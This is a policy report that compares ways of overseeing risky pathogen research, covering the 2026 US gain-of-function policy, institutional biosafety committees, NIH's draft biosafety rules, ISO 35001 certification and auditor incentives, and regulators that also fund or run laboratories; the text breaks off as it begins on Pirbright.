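An institution or scientist that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding immediately, in addition to the bar of up to five years. An honest mistake can bring these penalties, because they also apply to a failure to recognise and report banned research that nobody planned. The government may also treat a scientist's violation as the employer's.

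The policy also uses the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. Private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. To win, the government or the whistleblower must show that the falsehood was "material", roughly that it mattered to the decision to pay. Under the policy, every recipient must confirm in advance that compliance is material to payment. Courts still decide materiality for themselves, but the confirmation should make such cases easier to bring.

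Audits detect a false attestation only if the auditors pick the right file. A laboratory technician may know that the attestation was false, and the False Claims Act gives the technician a financial reason to report it. Scientists who make honest mistakes are usually not liable, because the Act requires at least reckless disregard for the truth, but they can still lose their grants.

### What was in place by December 2026

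The policy's deadlines run from 20 July 2026, when the White House approved it. The review body was due by 18 October. The funding agencies' guidance and a list of the foreign institutions and people they may not fund were due by 17 November. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees, appoint institutional contacts and start yearly training.

As of early December, neither the review body nor the agencies' guidance appears to have been made public. The U.S. Government calls the body "public-facing", so it would be odd to launch it quietly. One section of the policy gives the agencies 120 days to issue their guidance and another gives them 180, but NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter deadline. In late September, two biosafety specialists were still collecting comments on a white paper about what the guidance should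 contain, according to Pandora Report's *Syria's Chemical Weapons Legacy, US Dual-Use Oversight & WHO Biorisk Education* (2026).

Universities need that guidance for basic questions, such as whether they must have a review committee. One passage of the policy requires a committee only at institutions whose federally funded research could be dangerous gain-of-function research. Another requires one at every institution that receives federal life sciences money. Under the second passage, a small college that studies plant growth would have to find five qualified people for a committee that the first passage does not require.

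Meanwhile, a 2025 suspension remains in force. In May of that year, NIH's *Implementation Update* announced that the agency would stop accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research, and a June notice suspended existing projects. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports 40 paused projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. NIH will lift the suspension once both the review body and the guidance exist, so projects that the new policy may well allow have been waiting for more than a year.

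Experiments that make the tuberculosis bacterium resistant to drugs fit the third outcome on the list. Critics object that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, but it becomes much more dangerous when the treatments stop working. The paused scientists have nowhere to raise this objection until the review body starts work.

### The dispute over the definitions

The government's basic argument is that some experiments are not worth the risk and that taxpayers should not pay for them. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports three principles from NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya: some research is too risky to pursue, the whole biomedical research system must assess and monitor its risks, and researchers, institutions and funders must answer for how they evaluate and report high-risk work. The government also says it has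 replaced several complex and subjective policies with one clear standard.

Microbiologists dispute that last claim. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) supports oversight but calls the definitions broad and the line between banned and borderline research ambiguous. It argues that, with penalties this high, the policy will hold back research that the country needs to prepare for outbreaks. ASM's members do this research, so it has an interest in looser rules. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting useful work.

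Criticism from Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist, is harder to discount because he has long wanted stricter controls on risky pathogen research. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes him as saying that the ways the government could apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, told reporters that the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research, according to Huxiu.

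Any risk-based rule is somewhat vague, but a footnote to the ban makes this policy harder to follow because it calls for weighing the potential benefits for vaccines and treatments against the potential harm. Two scientists who agree about how dangerous an experiment is but expect different benefits from it could therefore disagree about whether it is banned.

Guidance with worked examples, such as which ways of adapting a virus to mice are acceptable, could fix much of this. Without it, vague rules and severe penalties are likely to push careful scientists away from the subject, while less careful ones attest that there is no problem and face a modest chance of an audit.

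### Private money and computer models

The ban covers only federally funded research, but a university that takes federal life sciences money must also check its privately funded research against the definitions and report any banned or borderline work to its main federal funder once a year. The policy "strongly" encourages such universities to stop dangerous privately funded work but does not require them to.

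Institutions without federal funding have even fewer obligations. The policy encourages a company that alters West Nile virus with its investors' money to adopt equivalent oversight, and a refusal may count against the company if it later seeks a federal grant or contract. That may sway a start-up that hopes to sell vaccines to the government, but not a company that never expects to deal with it. According to the CITI Program, which trains research staff, the executive order behind the policy also calls for a strategy for research without federal funding. A working group is to consider new laws.

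The ban could widen the gap. A scientist who cannot get federal money for an experiment may find a private backer, and nobody at a company with no federal funding would have to report the work. It is too early to know how often this will happen. Containment laboratories are expensive, and many scientists would probably change the experiment instead.

This gap is smaller in Britain, because its rules on genetic modification apply whoever pays for the work. British funders add their own conditions to the law. The Wellcome Trust and two of the public research councils, for instance, have a joint policy of asking applicants to consider whether others could misuse their results. The German Research Foundation requires universities that take its money to adopt its code of good research practice, under which researchers must keep the risk of misuse in mind. These conditions are much milder than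 the American ban, because they leave most of the judgement to scientists. Mild conditions are enough, at least in Britain, because a regulator already reviews the experiment.

Purely computational research is exempt from the American policy unless it involves a foreign institution or person on the government's list. A scientist may therefore use federal money to design a new virus with software, but a proposal to build that virus falls under the policy. The exemption makes sense because a virus that exists only on a computer cannot infect anyone. But a published design could help someone else build the virus, and the policy counts dangerous information among the possible harms to society. For now, the White House plans to convene a group to monitor work that combines biology and artificial intelligence.

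### The draft NIH biosafety policy

NIH published a draft biosafety policy on 19 August 2026 that would close some of these gaps, but only at institutions that take its money. NIH's existing guidelines cover genetic engineering. The draft would extend them to laboratory research with any biohazard that poses a known or potential risk to human health, including unmodified pathogens, toxins, prions (misfolded proteins that cause brain disease) and genetically modified cells and organisms other than plants. An NIH-funded university that grows tuberculosis bacteria would have to follow NIH's rules even if it did no genetic engineering.

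The rules would cover all such research at any institution that receives NIH money, whoever funds the project. A university with one small NIH grant would have to apply them even to work funded by a drug company. The table compares the draft with the July policy.

| Type of work | July 2026 policy | Draft NIH biosafety policy |
|---|---|---|
| Project with NIH funding | Dangerous gain-of-function research banned; borderline research needs outside review | Applies to all biohazards |
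| Privately funded project at a university with NIH grants | University checks it and reports banned or borderline work yearly | Applies to all biohazards |
| Project at a company with no federal funding | Encouraged to adopt equivalent oversight | Encouraged to follow it |
| Design of a virus on a computer | Exempt unless it involves a listed foreign institution or person | Not covered |

The wider scope of the draft does not extend the July ban to privately funded work, because the draft is about doing hazardous work safely, while the July policy is about whether some of it should happen at all. The draft would also not cover every harmful pathogen. For example, it would exclude foot-and-mouth virus because that virus does not endanger people.

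Public comments closed on 19 October. The rules would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version and would apply to both existing and new grants. NIH would approve a written assurance from each institution and set the containment level for some new or unusual agents, but each institution's own biosafety committee would do most of the reviewing.

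## Review by an institution's own biosafety committee

The United States has thousands of institutional biosafety committees (IBCs), according to NIH. They mostly review how to do experiments without infecting anyone. The July 2026 policy adds a separate review entity to consider whether a project is too dangerous to fund.

### How a committee reviews an experiment

NIH (2024) requires a committee to have at least five members, who together must know enough about genetic engineering to judge its risks. At least two must represent the surrounding community and have no other tie to the institution. A county health official would qualify. An institution that works at containment level 3 or 4 must also appoint a biosafety officer, who sits on the committee. NIH recommends, but does not require, a member from the technical staff, who often do the hands-on work.

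Suppose a scientist wants to inject mice with a virus that carries an added gene but cannot replicate. The scientist proposes a containment level and working practices, and sends the committee a protocol describing the virus, the gene and what staff will do with the animals. The committee assesses the containment level for itself and considers the rooms, procedures and staff training. NIH's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting Minutes Template and Points to Consider* (2025) includes a sample decision for such work, which requires extra care with needles, level 2 containment for the injections and the next 72 hours, and level 1 after that.

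The committee can approve the project, approve it on conditions, or defer it until the scientist supplies more information. It can also refuse, although the template has no sample motion for that. A typical condition is that the safety officer must inspect the laboratory's safety cabinets before work starts.

Some decisions take a lot of expertise. A flu virus with a minority of its genes from H5N1 bird flu normally needs an enhanced level 3 laboratory. The committee may allow level 2 if its risk assessment supports the change and federal officials have excluded the virus from the select agent rules. NIH tells the committee to consider whether the virus grows less well and causes milder disease than its parent in at least two animal species. A committee without a virologist would struggle to judge this, and NIH offers to put committees in touch with flu experts.

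NIH must also approve work with the genes for the most potent toxins, and it sets the containment level for experiments that its guidelines do not cover. Scientists can begin some low-risk experiments on the day they file the paperwork, and the committee reviews the work afterwards.

Once work is under way, the scientist must bring any change in the protocol back to the committee. The committee reviews approved research "periodically", with no set interval, and the safety officer inspects laboratories. NIH receives a yearly roster of committee members with their biographies, and reports of serious accidents and violations, but it does not routinely receive protocols or votes. NIH has reminded grantees that if it finds an institution has broken the guidelines, it can cut off funding for this research or require NIH approval for the institution's projects. But until recently it had little routine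 information that could help it identify a committee that approved everything.

### The case for and against local review

The main argument for local review is that risk depends on details an outsider cannot easily see. Two laboratories may grow the same virus at the same containment level, one with a technician who has twenty years' experience and the other with new students. Their forms could look identical. Gillum and Vogel (2026), in *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure*, argue that such details are lost when an institution puts its judgement into standard categories for federal reviewers. Their white paper draws on a survey, workshops and a two-day meeting of biosafety professionals in March 2026.

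Local committees can also be quick, but speed depends on the institution. The University of Florida's *2025 Meeting Minutes* lists two meetings a month from June to December, so a scientist there rarely waits long for the next one. The committee at James Madison University meets only when someone has submitted a protocol, and not at all in the summer.

Trust is harder to assess. Scientists may find it easier to raise a problem with a safety officer at their own institution than with a federal agency that can take away a grant. But closeness can also keep people quiet. Safety staff told Gillum and Vogel that raising concerns could damage their relationships and influence, and that people therefore soften, delay or withhold warnings.

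The obvious objection to these committees is that members review their colleagues' work. NIH bars members from reviewing a project that they work on or have a direct financial interest in, except to answer questions. Such conflicts arise easily at a small institution. Texas A&M University-San Antonio's *IBC Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that the chair declared a conflict because the protocol under discussion was the chair's own. The current rule does not expressly cover looser ties, such as when a member reviews a protocol from their department head or from a friend who will soon review theirs.

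Recusal does not remove the institution's own interest either. A university receives income from the grants that fund the experiments its committee reviews, and it usually employs everyone on the committee except the outside members. In ABSA International (2026), a submission to NIH from the main association of biosafety professionals, one biosafety officer complained that the person who recruits star scientists and hands out grant money may also oversee compliance. Star scientists may be the hardest to oversee. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) cites research by Basbug and colleagues, who found that high-status scientists often resist safety requirements.

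The two outside members are the main safeguard against all this, but a weak one. Insiders can outvote them on any committee of five or more. NIH (2026), in a draft template for minutes, recommends but does not require that a quorum include at least one outside member, so a committee could approve a project with neither present. Outsiders are also hard to recruit. ABSA International complains that NIH reduces the number of eligible people by limiting how far away they may live and by what it counts as a conflict of interest.

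Some institutions, including clinical trial sites, pay a company to run their committee. This takes the decision away from the researchers' close colleagues, but it also gives up much of the local knowledge that justified local review, and the company depends on the institution for its fee.

### What biosafety professionals report

The survey behind the white paper ran from early March to 10 April 2024. It went to 1,096 biosafety professionals and committee contacts, and 541 responded, including 520 in the United States. Among respondents who gave the number of biosafety staff at their institution, about four in ten reported two or fewer, and about a third reported five or more.

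Larger teams reported better oversight. Respondents rated their workplace's system for reporting rule-breaking on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.32 for one-person teams and 3.99 for teams of five or more. Institutions with large teams were also more likely to review potentially dangerous experiments that federal policy did not require them to review (56 per cent, against 20 per cent for one-person teams). However, respondents were rating their own workplaces, and institutions with large teams tend to do more of the risky research. The survey did not measure whether better-staffed institutions had fewer accidents.

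University respondents rated financial support for select agent oversight, which the law requires, at an average of 2.87 out of 5. They gave 2.13 for oversight of research that others could misuse and 1.83 for oversight of work on enhanced pandemic pathogens, both of which rested on funding policies. Universities seem to pay first for the oversight that the law requires, which is a point in favour of statutory licensing.

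ABSA International surveyed its field in 2025 and 2026, and its submission reproduces anonymous comments with the number of "likes" each received. In one of the most popular, with 12 likes, the commenter wanted IBCs to have the same standing as the committees that review research on animals and human subjects, and warned against administrators with no laboratory experience "rubber stamping" approvals. Another commenter, whose comment received nine likes, argued that oversight should move from NIH to agencies with regulatory powers. A safety officer who had moved from defence research to a university reported "almost zero consequences" there for breaking the rules unless people were in obvious danger.

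Comments like these show what worries the profession but not how common the problems are. Its members would also gain authority and bigger budgets from stronger committees. Even so, it is significant that many of them think a funding agency is the wrong body to oversee their work.

Local review can also be inconsistent. Participants at the workshop on the 2024 policy told Gillum and colleagues that two institutions could read the same rules and reach different decisions. A virologist who changes jobs may therefore find that an experiment that needed no extra review at one university needs it at another. Local review is meant to allow some variation, because laboratories differ. But when the variation comes from different readings of a rule, the scientist's employer determines the level of protection, and the people living near the laboratory have no say.

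The white paper's most useful observation is that oversight concentrates on approvals, inspections and accidents, while much of the risk arises in between, as staff leave, experiments grow and equipment changes. Scientists are supposed to report changes to the protocol, but many of these shifts don't involve a change to the protocol. A distant regulator would also have difficulty noticing them. A safety officer in the building is better placed to do so, provided that other duties leave the officer enough time.

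### From minutes on request to minutes online

NIH's guidelines have long required institutions to give the public their committee minutes on request. In the 2000s the Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, tested whether they complied. It asked for records from 439 committees at universities, institutes and companies, and judged that fewer than 5 per cent provided an "adequate" level of public oversight, according to The UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds*.

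Edward Hammond, whose survey assessed 218 college and university committees, argued that they were not ready for the job the government was then giving them, reviewing research that terrorists could misuse (GMWatch, *Breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities*, 2005). Committees and NIH officials replied that many universities had misunderstood broadly written guidelines. There was certainly some confusion, as *Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Committee Meetings* (Patterson, 2004), a memo from the head of the NIH office in charge, mentions a number of queries about how to prepare minutes and who could see them.

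The Sunshine Project (2006) sent committees a second survey, gave them about six weeks to answer, and warned that it would report non-respondents to NIH.

The first survey measured how committees handled requests for paperwork, and a campaign group judged what was "adequate". A committee that ignored a letter from activists may still have reviewed experiments carefully. But the minutes were the only evidence of careful review available to outsiders, so the results do show that the public could not check. Later survey data, collected from hundreds of institutions over four to five years, also showed serious continuing problems, according to CISAC's *Institutional Biosafety Committees*, the abstract of a talk at Stanford University.

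For meetings from 1 June 2025, NIH requires institutions to post approved minutes on their own websites instead of relying on people to request them. NIH also publishes the names and roles of committee members. Institutions may redact trade secrets and details that would compromise security, but not the names of scientists or committee members. They also may not redact the agents in use, including select agents, if that information is already public.

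NIH had to push institutions to comply. In December 2025 it began requiring each committee's registration to include the web address of its minutes. WCG, a company that runs committees for other institutions, had been posting its clients' minutes on its own site. NIH told the company that this did not count, according to a notice to clients, *Public Posting of IBC Meeting Minutes on an Institutional Website* (Doyle 2026). The location matters because local residents are more likely to look on a nearby hospital's website than on that of a contractor they have never heard of.

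Anyone can now repeat much of the Sunshine Project's survey without writing to institutions for their minutes, and can ask better questions, such as how often a committee defers a project or how often its outside members attend. Minutes should include the risks that members discussed, the containment level, any conflicts of interest and the vote. But they need not attribute remarks to anyone, and each institution writes its own. Committees may also hold their real debates before the meeting because they know the public can read the minutes.

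### Assurances and delegated review in the 2026 draft

The draft biosafety policy of August 2026 would go further, as the table shows. The table is based on the draft and on a comparison by NIH (2026).

| | Current rules | 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| What NIH receives | Committee registration and a yearly roster | Written assurance, which NIH must approve, lasting up to four years |
| Roster | NIH posts it | Institution posts it and keeps it current |
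| Minutes | Posted online; template optional | Posted online for at least five years; template compulsory |
| Length of an approval | No fixed limit | Three years, then a new application |
| Approval by one member or a subgroup | Not permitted | Permitted for lower-risk work |

In the assurance, a senior official would promise that the institution will comply, name the people responsible, and link to its procedures, roster, minutes and incident reports. Nobody at the institution could do research under the policy until NIH had approved the assurance, and NIH could later restrict or withdraw its approval. This is close to a licence for the institution, although it would bind only those that take NIH money. The resemblance is limited, because the draft does not list inspections among NIH's duties. The committee also would not need certification from an outside body.

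Delegated review would let one committee member, or a small group, approve certain work for the whole committee. Eligible work would include unmodified risk group 2 agents such as *Salmonella*, genetically modified risk group 1 organisms and well-characterised cell lines. Reviewers could refer difficult cases to the full committee, which would hear of every delegated approval and record it in the minutes. ABSA International had asked for a similar system that also covered some modified risk group 2 agents, but NIH would leave those with the full committee.

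The change would relax oversight less than it seems to. NIH's current rules do not cover unmodified *Salmonella* at all, so requiring even one reviewer would add oversight. For some genetically modified mice, a scientist can now start work as soon as they file a registration, whereas the draft would require approval first. The change would mainly save time on routine projects that now wait for a full meeting. But one colleague's judgement would replace that of a group with at least two outsiders, and a committee that hears of the approval afterwards may be reluctant to reopen it. The potential harm from risk group 2 agents is usually modest, but accidents with them are common, as Canada's figures show.

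### Germany's committees for security-relevant research

In Germany, local ethics committees review "security-relevant research", meaning work that others could misuse to cause serious harm. The German Research Foundation and the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences, recommended in 2014 that research institutions set up these committees. They cover every discipline, not only biology. Scientists are expected to consider the risk of misuse themselves and to consult the committee about doubtful cases. A joint committee of the two bodies supports the local ones.

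No statute created the German committees, and they mainly give advice. In the same year, the German Ethics Council, which advises the government and parliament, proposed a law with a national commission to review the most dangerous research, but parliament did not enact it. Still, less depends on the German committees than on an IBC, because German law separately requires official permission for genetic engineering at the higher containment levels. If a committee overlooks such a project, a public authority will still have considered its containment, though not necessarily whether someone else could misuse the results.

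The committees appear to handle few cases, and they have no general duty to publish minutes. The light caseload may mean that little German research is dangerous in this way, or that scientists do not recognise doubtful cases or prefer not to raise them. Outsiders faced the same uncertainty when the American review group received only three projects in five years. There is no good evidence on whether the German committees have prevented any harm. Their main effect may come earlier, when a scientist who expects to explain an experiment to colleagues designs it differently, but such changes leave no record.

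## Biorisk management standards and certification

While biosafety committees mostly judge experiments one at a time, a management-system standard covers how the whole laboratory is run, including what happens between approvals. The standard sets out how an organisation should identify its risks, decide who handles them and check that its precautions work. The best-known of these laboratory standards are voluntary, and a laboratory can pay an auditor to certify to outsiders that it follows one.

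### What a management-system standard requires

ISO, a federation of national standards bodies, publishes the main international standard for managing biosafety and biosecurity risks (together called "biorisk") in laboratories, ISO 35001, *Biorisk management for laboratories and other related organisations* (2019). Under the standard, top managers must adopt a policy, provide enough money and staff, and assign roles, including a biorisk committee and an adviser. The laboratory must then assess its risks, choose precautions, train people, rehearse emergencies, audit itself, investigate incidents and correct their causes.

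Under ISO 35001, a laboratory has to work out where its staff use needles, decide how to manage the risk, record the injuries that still happen and make changes when they recur. This covers problems that a list of required equipment would miss, such as a technician who has safe needles but no training. Other rules might require needles that retract after use, or a level 3 laboratory for tuberculosis bacteria, and an inspector can check either in minutes.

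Because of this flexibility, the laboratory makes many of the decisions on which an auditor will judge it. Kembi and Casey-Moore (2024) used the example of stock records in a training session for laboratories, *ISO 35001:2019 Biorisk Management for Laboratories*. The standard requires an "accurate, verifiable inventory" based on the risk assessment, but the laboratory must still decide what counts as accurate, who keeps the inventory and how often to check it. A certificate therefore shows that a laboratory has a working process for managing risk. It is much weaker evidence of how much risk remains, and it does not show whether a particular experiment should go ahead.

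### From CWA 15793 to ISO 35001

ISO 35001 grew out of the *Laboratory biorisk management standard* (CWA 15793), which the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) published in 2008. CWA 15793 was a workshop agreement, which is easier to produce than a full European standard because the workshop's participants fund the work and decide the content. The 76 participants came from 24 countries and territories, including Ghana, China and the United States, and WHO also took part. They left out risk groups and containment levels so that laboratories could use the agreement alongside any national system.

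The participants renewed the text in 2011 without technical changes, but CEN's national members asked them to stop calling it a "standard". The foreword to CEN's *Laboratory biorisk management* (2011) warns against treating it as an official standard.

ISO first tried to produce an international version, *Laboratory biorisk management system*, but deleted the project in May 2016. A second attempt produced ISO 35001 in November 2019, and CEN withdrew the old agreement in September 2023.

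The international standard has 26 pages, compared with the agreement's 46, and laboratories needed help applying it. To help them, ISO published *Implementation guidance for biorisk management for laboratories and other related organizations* in January 2026, which adds no requirements. ISO is also revising the standard. It registered the project in November 2025, according to ISS, Serbia's standards body, and ABSA International expects the new edition by November 2028 at the latest.

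### How a laboratory gets certified

A laboratory usually starts with a gap analysis, which compares what it already does with what the standard requires. CDC and the Association of Public Health Laboratories did this at four American public health laboratories, using a checklist of 184 yes-or-no items. Three of the laboratories met the standard on 82 to 84 per cent of the points assessed, and the fourth on 43 per cent. None of the four had adequate objectives for managing biorisk, and three had gaps in their audit arrangements. Kembi and Casey-Moore described the biorisk adviser at one laboratory as "stretched thin".

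Eleven Indonesian university laboratories had a similar weakness. *Worth the risk?* (Morris, 2024) describes a study that scored them on 202 items and found that they did worst on evaluating their own performance, mainly because most had never audited their biorisk system. Both samples are small, but they suggest that laboratories find it easier to take precautions than to check whether the precautions work.

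After closing the gaps, the laboratory hires a certification body, because ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. Certification audits of management systems usually have two stages. The auditors first read documents such as the policy, risk assessments and internal audit reports to see whether the laboratory is ready. They then visit, interview staff, watch some of the work and compare it with the documents.

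Auditors classify nonconformities as major or minor. A major one casts doubt on whether the management system works, for example if nobody has investigated any accidents. A minor one is an isolated lapse, such as a missing training record. The laboratory must correct major problems before it gets the certificate, but a credible plan to fix minor ones is normally enough. The auditors return at least once a year to check parts of the system, and the certificate expires after three years unless the laboratory passes a fuller audit.

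### Who pays the auditor

The laboratory chooses its certifier and pays the fee. A national accreditation body is supposed to keep the certifier honest by checking its competence and methods, and it can withdraw accreditation if the certifier does poor work.

This second layer, the accreditation of certifiers, barely exists for ISO 35001. According to Morris, who relies on a personal communication from a specialist, Indonesia was the only country in mid-2024 that listed ISO 35001 as a standard for which certifiers could be accredited. MUTU International sells certification under the Indonesian version. A New Zealand laboratory could have hired a foreign auditor, but the New Zealand authorities would not have recognised the certificate.

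The payment arrangement matters because an auditor who fails clients may lose them. The clearest evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where industrial plants hired and paid private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, found that the auditors reported 7 per cent of plants exceeding the legal limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59 per cent.

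The researchers then tested a remedy in a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For 233 of them, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent other people to recheck some of the readings. In the second year they added a bonus for accuracy, according to 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes. False reports of compliance fell by 80 per cent, and Duflo and colleagues found that the plants also cut their pollution. Because the changes were made together, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

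Lenient auditing could be a bigger or smaller problem in laboratories than in factories. A second auditor can measure a chimney's emissions again, but it is harder to prove that an auditor was too generous about a laboratory's risk assessment. However, a laboratory that seeks a voluntary certificate often wants to improve, so it has less reason to look for a lenient auditor. The incentive to find one is probably strongest when a laboratory cannot operate without the certificate.

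### How many laboratories use the standard

According to Morris, few laboratories anywhere had sought certification by mid-2024, and none in New Zealand. Exact numbers are hard to find. Hadshar (2023) reports in *An overview of standards in biosafety and biosecurity* that an expert who helped set up the standard also doubted that many laboratories had adopted it. Hadshar spent about 40 hours on the overview and drew on anonymous interviews with experts, so its conclusions are informed impressions more than findings.

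Cost is one obstacle to adopting ISO 35001, which calls for investment in infrastructure and sustained attention from senior managers. Laboratories normally have to buy the text, but in the United States, CDC's *Access to ISO 35001:2019 Biorisk Management for Laboratories and Other Related Organisations* (2024) offers it free to clinical laboratories. Some Australian laboratories have followed parts of the standard without seeking a certificate.

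Certification also brings most laboratories little benefit. A manufacturer may need a certificate to win a contract, but a university virologist's grant seldom depends on ISO 35001 certification.

### Whether certified workplaces are safer

There is little evidence on whether certification under ISO 35001 prevents laboratory infections. Hadshar was 90 per cent confident that the evidence base for biosafety standards in general is poor, partly because the standards rarely require laboratories to report outcomes that researchers could compare.

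The nearest good evidence comes from OHSAS 18001, a general workplace safety standard whose successor, ISO 45001, has the same basic structure as ISO 35001. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with official injury data for American workplaces. It matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group. Certification reduced injuries and illnesses by an estimated 20 per cent, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by an estimated 24 per cent.

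Certified workplaces also had fewer injuries than comparable ones before certification. This suggests that voluntary certification is least likely to attract the workplaces that most need a better system.

Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, studied 211 manufacturers listed on American stock markets and also found that safety improved after certification. The gains were larger in firms with complex operations in which a problem at one step quickly affects the next. High-containment laboratories share some of these features, which is mildly encouraging. But across six Iranian companies, three of them certified, injuries were no lower in the certified years.

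These results probably apply best to common laboratory accidents, such as cuts and spills. They provide little evidence about rare escapes that start outbreaks, because ordinary injury figures include no comparable events.

### Three ways to use a standard

The same kind of standard can have very different force depending on what the law attaches to it.

| | Voluntary alone | Guidance inside a statutory regime | Certification required by law |
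|---|---|---|---|
| Example | ISO 35001 in the four American pilot laboratories | The US biosafety manual under the select agent rules | Level 3 and 4 laboratories in Singapore |
| Who checks | The laboratory, or an auditor it hires | Government inspectors | A private certifier that the government has approved |
| If the laboratory falls short | It may lose a certificate, if it has one | The regulator can use its legal powers | It cannot lawfully hold the listed agents |

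The American example in the middle column is an advisory manual from CDC and NIH. Under the select agent rules, laboratories should consider it when they write their biosafety plans. Guidance like this can change faster than a regulation and still have a regulator's backing, but it can also end up being treated as a checklist. One expert told Hadshar that this has happened in the United States because inspectors lack the expertise for the more consultative approach that Britain and Canada take.

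Singapore's arrangement is the strictest of the three. A certification body must approve a laboratory's building and how the laboratory runs it before the laboratory may possess the more dangerous listed agents. According to the Singapore Ministry of Health's *Certified Facility*, registration with the ministry lasts only as long as the certificate. Nanyang Technological University's level 3 laboratory, for example, has had to recertify every year. The laboratory must also consult the ministry and the certifier before it changes the structure. An ISO 35001 certificate would not be enough, because although Singapore has adopted ISO 35001 as a national standard, level 3 laboratories must meet a separate Singapore standard for such facilities.

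The ministry approves each certification body for up to five years and can revoke the approval. The body needs accreditation from the Singapore Accreditation Council and at least two certifiers, one with expertise in biorisk management and one in containment engineering. Certification bodies therefore answer to both the ministry and the council, which is more supervision than ISO 35001 auditors get almost anywhere.

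But the laboratory still hires and pays the certifier. Prospective certifiers must also supply at least three testimonials from previous clients, according to Singapore Ministry of Health's *MOH Approved Facility Certification Body and Certifier*. The testimonials are meant to prove experience, but they give certifiers another reason to stay on good terms with the laboratories they judge. Laboratories must tell the ministry about an audit one to two months ahead, so officials at least know when it will happen. Singapore could borrow more of the Gujarat remedy by collecting the fees centrally and rechecking some audits. Random assignment would be harder because a small country probably has few qualified certifiers.

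The required certificate is also limited in scope. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* gave Singapore 18 points out of 20 for its biosafety rules and none out of 10 for its oversight of research that others could misuse. These scores rate the written rules, not compliance with them.

### Quick to spread, or a substitute for law

Supporters of voluntary standards argue that they spread between countries more easily than laws, because parliaments are slow and legal systems differ, while a laboratory can adopt a standard quickly. Two experts told Hadshar that some governments will never adopt American rules on principle, but those governments may accept an international standard. King's College London calls ISO 35001 "low-hanging fruit" because it already exists and fits alongside national law. It could matter most in countries planning their first level 4 laboratories, since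 many of those countries have weak biosafety rules.

Laboratories in many countries use WHO's biosafety manual and the American one, both of which are free. ISO 35001 has been available since 2019 but has spread slowly, so being easy to adopt across borders is evidently not enough without money, recognised auditors or somebody who asks for the certificate. King's College London wants existing networks of regulators and laboratories to promote the standard and help create an international mechanism for auditing it, which would fill some of these gaps.

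Critics worry that a voluntary standard lets governments put off legislation. Their best example is NIH's 1970s guidelines on genetic engineering, which both supporters and opponents widely believed had prevented regulation. Preventing regulation was one of the main aims of the scientists who organised the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for the new techniques. According to Paul Berg, one of the organisers, companies may have followed the guidelines more faithfully than the universities that NIH funded. But nobody could compel a company to follow them, and the United States still has no general licensing law for pathogens.

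The voluntary rules from Asilomar delayed legislation in the United States but gave other countries a basis for their own rules. Another organiser told Hadshar that scientists went home from the conference and helped set up regulatory regimes in line with its recommendations. The difference may lie in what governments did next. Britain, for instance, made notification of genetic modification work a legal duty, while the United States kept its guidelines as a condition of NIH funding.

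ISO 35001 has probably not prevented much regulation, because so few laboratories use it. Certification would be more likely to take the place of regulation if a government planning its first level 4 laboratory offered a certificate as proof that it needed no regulator. A law like Singapore's avoids this by requiring laboratories to have the certificate before they can hold the agents, and by letting a ministry suspend their registration at any time.

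## Regulators that also fund, run or promote laboratories

A private certifier may be lenient with a laboratory because the laboratory pays its fee. Government regulators don't have that problem, but many belong to a department that also funds, runs, buys from or promotes the work they regulate. These are called promotional regulators. Britain had one in 2007, when foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a site whose main customer was the regulator's department. The government then moved inspection to a separate agency, so Britain is a rare case where we can compare the two arrangements.

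### Four conflicts of interest

A regulator that funds a project has already judged it worth the money. If it later finds the laboratory unsafe, it has to interrupt work it chose and explain that choice to the public, so it has a reason to disclose less. NIH is in this position with every grantee that follows its biosafety guidelines. A funder does have one advantage as a regulator because it can cut off money quickly.

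A regulator whose parent body runs laboratories has to inspect colleagues. Suspending one of those laboratories would halt the parent body's own work, and publicising its failings would embarrass the senior officials who set the regulator's budget. The main danger is that the regulator will penalise the parent body's laboratories less than others.

A department may be able to buy the tests, vaccines or research it needs from only one laboratory. It will then hesitate to withdraw that laboratory's licence, and may keep renewing it while hoping for improvements.

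A department with a duty to help an industry grow may weaken its oversight of that industry by writing light rules or paying for few inspections. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress created a separate regulator in 1974. According to GAO, a Senate committee described the change as a response to growing criticism that the two jobs conflicted.

These pressures can affect a regulator even when everyone is honest, and they are hard to detect from outside, because a regulator that is short of staff or knowledge will also issue lenient licences and make few visits. Britain's regulator had both problems in 2007.

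### Pirbright before the escape

The Institute for Animal Health, which studied and diagnosed livestock diseases, shared its laboratory site at Pirbright in Surrey with Merial, which made animal vaccines, and a small firm called Stabilitech. The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra), the farming ministry, licensed and inspected the site's work with animal viruses.

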